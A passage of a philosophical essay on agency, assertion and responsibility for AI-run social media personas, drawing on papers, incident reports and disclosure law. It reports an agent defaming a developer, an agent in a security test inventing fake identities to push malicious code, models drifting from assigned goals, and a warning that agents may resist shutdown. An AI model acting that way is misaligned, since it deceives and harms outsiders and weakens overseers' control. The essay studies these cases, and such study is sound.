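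Nyholm's view is harder to assess. The operator set the goal and could have stepped in at any time, which is all that his definition of supervision strictly requires. But his examples involve people who are paying attention, and the operator told the program to stop asking. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's farewell to the program, "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out". The "we" is weak evidence of joint action, since people also say "we made it" to their cars.

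Observers also had trouble classifying Rathbun. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists it both among those who deployed the system and among the systems involved. The entry also lists matplotlib, a plotting library, among the AI systems, so the double listing may just be a mistake. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that observers had no structural basis for attributing agency to anything except the program, because the operator was absent. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the program, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. This shows how people reacted when they couldn't see an operator, although Rathbun did have one.

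### When the operator is a program

In the cases discussed so far, the operator has been a person or a company, but in July 2026 a program took that role during a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off some safeguards, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The code was refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

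The fake identities were tools if any personas are, because they had no ends of their own and existed only to get the code approved. But it is hard to say whose. Nobody at AISI knew about them at the time, so no person was using them. If anything was, it was the program, and using something as a means to an end is normally what an agent does. Someone who thinks the program isn't an agent would do better to say that it quasi-used the identities, in Chalmers's sense, which leaves open whether it really used anything. They could instead call the identities a by-product of AISI's test, like a faulty satnav's wrong turns, but that would understate how well the identities suited their purpose.

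AISI did set the goal, since the agent was trying to solve the problem it was given. The agent resembles an employee who is told to win a contract and forges the references. The employer chose the goal, but the forgery is still the employee's act if the employee knew what they were doing.

AISI could not determine in its report when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it took the situation to be fictional. On Davidson's account, this matters even if the model can act. A player who lies to what they think is a game character, and later learns that a real person was answering, has deceived that person, but not intentionally.

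## Who is speaking when a persona posts, and who answers for it?

The fake identities in the AISI test acted by talking, as nearly all personas do. Suppose Rosa's shop starts stocking a hand cream, and her account posts, "I've used this every night since March, and my hands have never been softer." A human influencer who posted this without trying the cream would be lying. Rosa has no hands and can't have used it, but it is much less clear who has lied to her followers, or whether anyone has told them anything.

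### What it takes to assert something

A person can say a sentence without asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. On one influential view, asserting something also requires committing oneself to it. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel 2022) explains that someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania can be accused of error if it isn't, and of something worse if they had no grounds for saying so or were lying. An actor who says "Alas, poor Yorick" on stage risks neither accusation. We also expect people who assert something to defend it when challenged, and to take it back if it proves unfounded.

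A promise commits the speaker to a particular person to do something. If you promise a neighbour that you'll mow their lawn, you owe the mowing to that neighbour and not to the whole street. On most accounts, to lie is to assert what you believe is false, so a thing that can't assert can't lie. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that our concept of assertion depends on the speaker being able to decide whether to say what they believe. A machine whose output follows directly from its internal state can malfunction but can't be insincere.

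The hand cream post claims that the cream softens hands, which may be true, and that the speaker has used it since March, which can't be true of Rosa.

### Does the owner assert it?

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argues that a machine can supply the content of a message while a person or company is responsible for it. Nickel calls this proxy speech and compares it to an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour and lets her choose the brand. Lisa has to work out what to say in the shop, but anyone who wants to know why they bought wholewheat flour should ask Bart. Green and Michel also treat machines as proxies, and compare them to a spokesperson who announces that the city council has approved a new bus station, even though she voted against it.

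Nickel also allows for a kind of insincerity. A coffee chain might pay engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The system is supposed to give the fastest route but is designed not to. Rosa's post is similar if her file tells the model to claim personal experience of whatever the shop sells. In that case the owner is being insincere, even though the owner didn't write any of the post.

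But unlike the spokesperson, who says "the council", Rosa says "I", and the owner isn't claiming to have used the cream. At most, the owner is using the story about Rosa's hands to vouch that the cream works.

It is harder to see how an owner could assert a post they never saw, since asserting is deliberate. A defender of the proxy view can say that the owner endorsed the posts in advance. Williams and Bayne discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind all of them. A shop that runs a talkative account under its own name has arguably done much the same. But if nothing on the account connects Rosa to the shop, her readers have no reason to take her word as the shop's.

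Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxies in *AI assertion* (2025), and Williams and Bayne draw a dilemma from their discussion. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on someone else's assertion, while a proxy who chooses the words makes their own assertions about what the other party thinks. Rosa's model chooses its words, so it looks like the second kind of proxy. But that kind of proxy needs whatever understanding and beliefs other speakers need, and the point of the proxy view was to avoid having to decide whether the model has them.

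In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr objects that some machine promises don't belong to the company behind the machine. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that comes with a warning that it needs about a year to learn its user's habits. It "promises" to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and then doesn't. Amazon can check that the program works but can't find out why the order never went through, and it never said the assistant would get everything right. Löhr concludes that the broken promise isn't Amazon's, although we can hardly describe what happened without saying that something made a promise.

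This argument is weaker for Rosa because her customers, unlike Alexa's user, did not buy a device that was still learning or accept a warning about it. If Rosa's account promises a customer a weekly report on a seedling, the shop can send the report, even if it didn't expect the promise.

Löhr seems right that something is missing. The customer may feel that Rosa owes her an apology, and the account will produce one in seconds, but *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies. The owner can sincerely apologise for letting the account make promises nobody was keeping track of, but that is a different fault from forgetting a friend's seedling.

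### Does the system assert it, or come close?

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that some models trained for accuracy may meet the first. Williams and Bayne report that the second has three parts:

1. Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
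2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The third part excludes cases like a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to complaints, but it would be odd to call them a sanction, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of current AI systems, and conclude that these systems don't make assertions.

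Rosa's account could pass the first two parts. Customers can complain that the cream gave them a rash, and the model can read the complaints and stop recommending it. But if everyone stops believing Rosa, the shop loses money, and we have no reason to think the account loses anything it cares about.

Williams and Bayne agree that chatbots aren't full asserters, but they think that simply denying that chatbots assert overlooks how much of the capacity they have. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" The child may only partly grasp the words, what the listener knows, and the norms of conversation. Williams and Bayne call such an answer proto-assertion and think chatbots do something similar, though with different strengths and weaknesses.

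Part of their evidence is an experiment by Marks and Tegmark on two Llama models. They found patterns in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered these patterns, the models treated false statements as true, or true statements as false. This suggests that the models have states somewhat like beliefs that affect what they write.

Researchers could look for the same patterns while a model writes Rosa's post. If the model internally marked "I have used this cream" as false, the post would look less like a mistake. It might still be closer to acting than to lying, since actors also say things they know are false. To tell acting from lying, we would need to know whether the model's output depended on readers being deceived.

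Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that speech acts come in degrees. Their doubt seems fair for promises, because a customer who is promised a report on her seedlings either can demand it or can't. But we don't have to settle how much of a speaker something is before deciding who answers for it. For example, if a three-year-old promises a neighbour the family's lawnmower, the neighbour should talk to the parents.

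### Does nobody assert it?

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbot output is literally meaningless. According to the main theories of meaning, words mean something only if the speaker has the right intentions, follows conventions or has the right causal connection to the world, and Mallory thinks current chatbots meet none of these conditions. On this view, people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop.

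A prop can do its job whatever its maker intended. If the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, then in the play Brutus has used a dagger, whatever the banana farmer had in mind. Games of make-believe can also teach us about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we can learn from chatbots in a similar way.

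The players don't have to be deluded, either. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of delusion. Mallory points out that the secretary had watched him work on the program for months, and thinks it more likely that she was pretending.

Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. That is a reasonable objection to the view's account of the machine, but the view does explain how a follower can enjoy Rosa's post without believing that Rosa has a body.

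Mallory's view explains less about the cream. When an actress in a television advertisement says that a cream saved her skin, viewers know she is reading lines, but they still expect the company to stand behind the product. Similarly, a follower who knows that Rosa is invented can treat her hands as part of the story and the cream's effects as the shop's claim. Mallory's view then fits what the sentence says about her hands, and the proxy view fits what it says about the cream.

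A follower who thinks Rosa is real isn't playing, because she believes that a woman with sore hands tried the cream and liked it. If the owner knew the account would give this impression, the owner has deceived her, even without asserting anything. People often deceive without saying a word, for example by leaving the lights on when they go away so that burglars will think someone is at home.

### Can we blame the model?

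Whether a machine can assert something may depend on whether we can blame it. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting is an action, so only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons in a conversation. If they are right, a customer can't take the account's word for anything, though she can use its output as evidence, as she would a thermometer reading.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* gives a detailed argument that models are not responsible for what they write:

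1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Such an agent has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither of the capacities in step 2.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first step seems plausible. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, because the seizure doesn't express anything the person endorses. The third step is unnecessary because the conclusion follows from the other three.

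Most of the disagreement is about step 4. The paper's title refers to how a model picks each word. After "my hands feel", it might give "softer" a probability of 60%, "better" 30% and "younger" 10%, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The paper is surely right that a random draw isn't a choice. But an operator can usually turn the randomness down until the program always takes the most likely word. If anything in the system resembles choosing, it is in the processing that made "softer" likely, and the random draw isn't evidence about that processing either way.

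*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* also argues that models only learn statistical patterns, because training teaches them to predict the next word of existing text. It adds that sampling plays no part in training. This description of training is out of date for many current models, which developers also train by sampling answers from them and rewarding the better ones. Such training doesn't give a model commitments, but it means we can't rule them out by describing next-word prediction.

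The strongest reply to the paper comes from compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for what they do even if everything they do has causes. On one such view, responsibility depends on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. The paper accepts this standard but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But these aren't clearly alternatives, since electrical and chemical signals govern a brain's behaviour and people still respond to reasons.

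We can also test for responsiveness. Suppose the cream contains lanolin, which comes from sheep's wool, and a customer mentions that she is allergic to it. If the account withdraws its recommendation, and also adjusts its advice correctly for vegans and for people who already own a jar, it is responding to facts that are good reasons. The paper could answer that the model doesn't recognise them as reasons or regard the advice as its own. That may be true, but the paper gives little evidence for it beyond a description of how models work, and a similar description of a brain would make it look equally incapable.

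Its best example is a model that says one ought to keep promises, later defends breaking them, and cannot reconcile the two. A current model often can when both statements are in its input. Rosa's account has a simpler problem, because the text it receives on Thursday may not include the promise it made on Monday. A speaker that can lose track of its commitments this easily is a poor candidate for blame, even if it responds well to reasons within a single conversation.

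Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, reaches a similar verdict from the conditions that List and Pettit set for responsibility. An agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai doubts that AI systems meet the last condition, because being able to represent a moral judgement doesn't guarantee being able to act on it. For Rosa, control seems less of a problem, since the model could have written that customers like the hand cream. The doubt is more about whether the model really judges anything.

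*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. This doesn't follow from the five steps, which show at most that the model isn't to blame, and it may be that nobody is.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases of this kind. In one of his examples, which Löhr quotes, a lift in an office tower learns from traffic patterns how to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his company. We normally blame people only for what they could control and foresee, and the manufacturer could neither control nor foresee this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) summarises Matthias as arguing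 that society has to choose between banning such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for what they do.

The reply about foxgloves seems to fit, since the owner was asleep when the account sent it. But an owner who can't foresee a particular mistake can still foresee that there will be mistakes. Suppose that one reply in fifty is wrong, that errors are independent of each other, and that the account sends 200 replies a week. The owner should expect four wrong replies, and the chance of a week with none is:

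0.98^200 ≈ 0.018, or just under 2%

An owner who leaves the account unsupervised chooses to send customers about four wrong answers a week, and we can blame the owner for that choice. We can also blame MJ Rathbun's operator for telling the program to reply without asking first. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings, though he regarded this as a separate point.

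Suppose two owners supervise their accounts equally badly. One account makes a mistake that kills a dog, and the other's mistakes do no harm. The owners made the same choice, so if we blame them only for that choice, we should blame them equally, though the person whose dog died may find that hard to accept. The same problem arises when two drivers look at their phones and only one of them hits someone. Philosophers call this moral luck, and the problem is much older than learning machines.

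In some cases the owner may have done everything we could reasonably ask, such as testing the plant advice, blocking questions about poisons and reading the replies every evening. If a freak error still gets through, perhaps nobody is to blame. Some of Matthias's critics would call this an accident, like a tile falling from a well-kept roof, and that seems right.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In Rosa's case, several parties could be responsible, including the owner, the company that trained the model and the people who wrote the program that runs it. This may not comfort the customer, because each party can blame the others. Krook discusses this as the problem of "many hands" and proposes making users criminally liable for some of what their agents do, in certain cases even without proof of fault.

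### How the law decides who answers

Nickel imagined an airline whose ticketing system missed a price rise. The airline then disowned the sales because they didn't reflect its intentions. Air Canada tried something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said.

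The tribunal in British Columbia took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt should get about C$650 in damages. It didn't need to ask whether the chatbot had asserted anything. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but a California statute has since ruled out a similar defence. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

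Other laws deal with what the audience believes. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Rosa's account probably qualifies when it runs unattended, but Miquela's doesn't if her staff write her posts. It is debatable whether an account qualifies if its owner approves every draft.

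*Dark Partners*, by Ciani Sciolla, found no duty in European Union law to disclose that an influencer was virtual, but that was before the EU finished its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake, or to write published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must also disclose it. Such text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Companies whose systems generate content must mark it so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, though a 2026 amendment gave existing systems a few more months to comply.

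These duties cover only some of what Rosa does. The first applies to her replies to customers, but the duty for text on matters of public interest is unlikely to cover her praise for a hand cream. A realistic photograph of her may not count as a deepfake either, because under the Act a deepfake must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and Rosa doesn't exist.

Rules on advertising are more specific. Ciani Sciolla reports that India's advertising regulator has required virtual influencers since 2021 to tell consumers that they aren't dealing with a real person, and that France has required labels such as "virtual images" since 2023. New York has required advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers since June 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission's guides are the most relevant to the hand cream post. As Ciani Sciolla reads them, brands can be liable for what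 virtual influencers say, so a virtual influencer's posts should not imply that it is human or has used a product.

Customers can learn from a "virtual" label that a persona isn't a real person, but not who is behind the account. Kim and Wang (2023), in *The ethics of virtuality*, therefore want such accounts to name the person or company responsible for the content, which a customer with a rash would need to know.

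## What would have to change for a persona to act autonomously?

Robinson thought that virtual influencers might become agents once they used machine learning to create content without direct human input. His one possible example was Liam Nikuro, a Japanese-American character whose makers promised "AI technology" but gave no details. Rosa's account does what Robinson described whenever it runs unattended. But a simple horoscope program could also create content without direct human input, by picking one sentence about love and another about money at random from a long list. No person chooses the day's horoscope, yet the program has no aim in producing it. Better writing wouldn't change this, since the owner of a model could still choose its every topic, goal and rule.

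"Autonomy" can also mean several things. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, distinguish four:

- Self-driven: the system keeps going without human help.
- Self-regulating: it keeps itself in existence, as an organism does.
- Authentic: what it does comes from its own experience and learning, and not from manipulation.
- Self-governing: it follows rules that it has made for itself.

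A self-driving car has the first kind of autonomy, unlike a remote-controlled car (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades this kind from A.0, for a system that can only do what its operator dictates, to A.5, for one that does everything without oversight. Rosa's account would probably score A.4, because it usually runs by itself but the owner can still step in. This score doesn't measure whose goals the account serves. The paper grades goals on a separate scale, and only the top grade requires a system to generate its own goals without limit.

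### Starting unprompted and choosing the means

The philosopher Helen Steward describes an agent as something that can have matters "up to" it. When to eat and which way to go are up to a hungry animal, but whether it needs food is not. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier applies this idea to language models by asking whether a model can settle anything without a prompt and whether it can choose not to respond.

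A model-run account can at least decline to post, since Moltbook's checklist made new posts optional. A timer still starts each session, but the account could schedule some sessions itself. Suppose Rosa's account sets a reminder that will start a session in nine days, when a customer's seedling should have its first leaves, so it can ask about the plant. This probably needs no new technology, because *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that OpenClaw agents can modify their own configuration. To check that the account was choosing its own times, we could tell it about seeds that sprout at different speeds and see whether the reminders changed to match.

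Van Lier describes an agent's behaviour as predictable in outline but not in detail, and suggests that the randomness in a model's output might fit this description. A loaded die also fits it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil add a useful requirement that what an agent does must reflect what it has itself learned, which excludes the die because its past throws don't affect the next one. Rosa's account can use what it has recorded, so a note about last week's frost can change what it recommends today.

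The next condition is choosing the means to a goal, and it is the one current systems most clearly meet. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. The first six are representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating how well each option would serve them, deciding, planning, and learning from mistakes. The seventh is autonomy, which means exercising the other six more or less without outside control. In one example, a user asks an assistant for a cinema ticket, and it checks the listings and reviews, considers what the user usually likes, and buys a ticket. The agent in the AISI test went much further when it invented several people to get its code approved.

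### Forming and revising goals

In both examples, a person supplied the goal. Chai and Railton think this is still usual, and that current systems are free only to form plans and subgoals. Living agents also revise the goals themselves.

For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, a system has to form new goals to count as an agent at all. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything else it finds. Evolution gave the monkey the goal of eating, but the goal of cracking things open came from its own experience.

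One possible model for an autonomous persona is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character started with a paragraph about its job, relationships and tastes, much like a persona file, and then added its experiences to a memory. The researchers prompted one character, Isabella, to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, some of whom accepted and changed their plans for the day, and three of them invited more. The guests made their new plans in response to what had happened to them, though the researchers supplied the idea of a party.

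Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining this kind of memory with real-world tools and letting the system write new tools. They thought the result should count as a potential agent. An OpenClaw account now has much of this, so on their view, whether it counts as an agent depends largely on whether it forms new goals.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models without a task, three times each for ten cycles. He told them they could do what they wanted and fed each cycle's closing notes into the next. In seven runs the model set itself a project, in four it ran experiments on itself, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, which nobody had mentioned, then devised a new search algorithm based on them, wrote code for it and looked for bugs.

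But the prompt told the models that they were "designed for continuous exploration", so they chose only what to explore. Runs of the same model also made similar choices. All six runs of the two OpenAI models produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider attributes these patterns to training data and model design, not to self-awareness. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a similar agent, which sets its own tasks after taking in a user's prompts and feedback.

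An account would provide better evidence if it gave up a goal that someone had assigned to it. Suppose Rosa's account reads about how peat extraction damages bogs and stops promoting the shop's peat compost, although its file still includes that instruction. If it keeps this up for weeks, while copies that never read about the bogs go on promoting it, the account has revised a goal because of something it learned.

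### Holding a plan over time

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that planning over time is central to governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his idea of a "self-governing policy", a policy about which of our desires to treat as reasons when we deliberate. For example, someone might have a policy of giving no weight to a wish for revenge. Bratman thinks such policies can represent where the person stands because they help unify the person's life over time. For Rosa's account, the equivalent might be a policy of ignoring the chance of a sale whenever a customer's pet could be at risk.

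An account can't have such a policy unless it can stick to something, and researchers have tested this with a simulated investment fund. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every model it tested drifted from its goal under pressure during long tasks. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They told each model to maximise profit over 30 rounds of trading, while messages from stakeholders and others urged it to cut emissions. They then measured how far its investments had strayed from the goal:

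drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money working against it) ÷ total money

A score of 0 means that the model fully follows the goal, and 1 means that it has abandoned it. A fund with 80% of its money in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

Across ten runs each, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. But when Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered in the wrong direction, several continued that way. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this across versions of the experiment. Rosa's owner might therefore switch to a better model and find that it repeats the old one's mistakes because of the saved history. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

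In another version, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the model's standing instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This doesn't show that the models were acting independently, because the researchers couldn't tell whether they had rejected the new goal or failed to notice it.

These experiments test whether a model keeps a goal that somebody else gave it. To meet Bratman's condition, an account would have to adopt a policy of its own, keep it when a sale is tempting, and drop it when the reason for it no longer holds.

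### Do models have preferences of their own?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for preferences that nobody had written into the prompt. They had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start the one they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models generally chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors.

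In another experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and chose which one in each pair to answer. Nearly every model most preferred questions that invited the sort of thing models write when they can write anything. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess. With a gap of 600 points, a model would pick the more popular kind about 97% of the time. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

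Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. If so, some of a model's preferences are unintended. But models from ten providers largely agreed about the questions, which suggests a common source, perhaps the human writing they all learned from. The experiments tested separate choices rather than a month of posts under a persona file, so we don't know whether Rosa's account would keep these preferences if its owner rewrote the file.

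### Refusing for a reason

Suppose the owner tells Rosa's account to assure allergic customers that the hand cream contains no lanolin, when it does. An account that always obeys would do so. Chai and Railton argue that a safe agent needs some independent judgement, because the people in charge of it can be mistaken or malicious. They point out that children start at three or four to resist requests from adults that they see as harmful or unfair.

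Current models often refuse harmful requests, but they may be responding to certain words rather than to the harm. Suppose an account refuses its owner's instruction to say that a product is free of lanolin, an allergen it actually contains. The owner could test the refusal by repeating the instruction word for word after the manufacturer has removed the lanolin. If the account refused because of the harm, it should now comply, as long as it knows about the change. It should also refuse a politely worded instruction to hide some other allergen.

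Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in their standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions in every run, while several other models usually followed the user. This test shows whose orders a model follows when they conflict, but a model could score perfectly on it and still obey the order about lanolin.

Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. This preference could get in the way of honest advice. If Rosa's account can choose which comments to answer, it may skip the customer who killed her fern by overwatering it.

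Formosa and colleagues add that autonomy requires a decent range of options. They borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. An account that can only comment, upvote or follow has somewhat similar limits, though one with a web browser and an email address has many more options.

### Endorsing one's own motives

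Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other agents because they care which desires move them. An addict may want the drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt called the second want a second-order desire. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he acts on purpose, but against a desire he identifies with. Frankfurt's critic Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is just one more desire.

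Rosa's file could contain a second-order sentence, such as "You are glad that you love helping people." But the owner would have written that sentence, so it wouldn't be evidence that the account endorses anything. It would be more interesting if the account edited the file itself. Suppose that, after a month of complaints, it deletes the line about mentioning the shop and writes that it would rather customers trusted it. This looks like rejecting a motive, but it could also come from a trained habit of appeasing people who complain, or from text that a stranger planted.

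The owner could put the deleted line back without comment and see whether the account removes it again. In other copies, the owner could suggest the opposite edit and propose that Rosa mention the shop more. An account that accepts whichever edit someone suggests doesn't endorse either motive.

One of Szeider's runs shows why we shouldn't rely on what the model writes about itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by rereading its description of itself. It then wrote that the failed prediction was consistent with its nature, a claim it could have made whatever it had done.

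### Maintaining oneself

The bacterium in Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency has to keep itself alive, and Formosa and colleagues also begin with an organism whose goal is survival. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil leave out the need to survive so that their definition doesn't exclude software from the start.

Chai and Railton warn that AI agents may try to prevent people from interfering with them, because an agent can't achieve its goals once it is switched off. Rosa's account, though, would stay switched on in order to sell plants, whereas a bacterium doesn't stay alive to do a job for someone else. An account that earned its own hosting fees and repaired its own files would be more like the bacterium, although a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger also keeps itself going to some extent. Autonomy in the sense of governing oneself probably doesn't require keeping oneself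 going. A patient on a ventilator depends on other people and machines to stay alive, but she can still decide what to do with her savings.

The table lists the seven conditions. The third column describes an account like Rosa's, with memory, tools and permission to edit its own files.

| Condition | Who asks for it | Do accounts of late 2026 meet it? | What would show that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
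| Starting without a prompt | Van Lier raises it; Dung counts it towards autonomy | Partly: a timer usually starts each session | Reminders that match the account's own plans |
| Choosing means | Chai and Railton | Yes | Finding another way when one fails |
| Forming and revising goals | Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil; Formosa and colleagues | Subgoals and topics, yes; ends, not shown | Giving up an assigned end because of something learned |
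| Holding plans over time | Bratman | Often for assigned goals; not shown for policies of their own | Keeping its own policy until the reason for it goes |
| Responding to reasons | Formosa and colleagues; Chai and Railton | Partly | Refusals that depend on the facts, not the wording |
| Endorsing motives | Frankfurt; Formosa and colleagues | Not shown, though they can edit their files | Restoring its own edits and rejecting opposite ones |
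| Maintaining oneself | Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Keeping itself going by its own activity |

### Is current AI still "pre-programmed"?

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI has neither genuine agency nor autonomy:

1. Agency requires adapting flexibly to one's surroundings in pursuit of one's own goals.
2. Current systems only pursue objectives that people have set in advance, and can't modify their own behaviour.
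3. Autonomy also requires values that are one's own, together with skills and attitudes such as critical reflection and self-respect.
4. Training imposes a system's values, and the system can't critically revise them.

The second step is out of date for agents with memory and tools. MJ Rathbun, for example, ran with very little direction and was free to edit its own persona file. Memory notes let an account change its behaviour in response to past events. People still set most of the goals, as Chai and Railton say, but an account that can invent its own means and edit its own instructions isn't working within "rigid boundaries".

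Formosa and colleagues also hold software to a higher standard than the bacterium, which they accept as an agent even though it didn't choose survival as its goal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil treat software and the bacterium alike, because they think every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, "mother nature".

The last two steps are more convincing. Editing a file isn't the same as critically revising one's values, and the experiments described above don't show a model doing the latter. Formosa and colleagues add that a model can write "I respect myself" without having any self-respect. But they don't rule out limited artificial moral agency in the future.

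### Can installed goals be a system's own?

An account that met every condition in the table would still have started from goals that other people gave it. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, raised this problem at a symposium in May 2026. He argued that agents pursue their own ends, whereas people assign an AI system its goals (Facal, 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). A stronger version of the objection is that a goal a designer installs can never become the system's own.

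At the same event, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, since biology and upbringing shape us too. The shop owner may love plants because her grandmother did, an influence she didn't choose. If such influences kept a goal from being our own, hardly anyone would have goals of their own.

Formosa and colleagues respond by comparing current AI to someone who grew up under severe oppression. A woman raised to believe that her opinions don't matter may still believe it after thinking it over, yet many philosophers would deny that the belief is fully her own. But her case differs from an ordinary childhood partly because her upbringing left her unable to question what it taught her. If that is the problem, the objection depends on whether a system can revise its goals, which we can test.

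Philosophers have argued about similar cases in the debate over free will. Derk Pereboom imagines Professor Plum, who kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him strictly as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible in the last.

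If Pereboom is right, installed goals threaten everyone's responsibility, not just a model's. But Plum intends to kill his victim in all four cases, or at least in the last three, so the argument is no reason to think that a system with installed goals can't act on purpose.

Alfred Mele devised a case that is closer to training a model. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will do a particular thing thirty years later. If an identical egg had formed by chance in an identical world, he would have had the same abilities and made the same decisions. So the goddess's plan doesn't make him less able to reflect on his goals or change them, though someone might still hold that it makes him less responsible.

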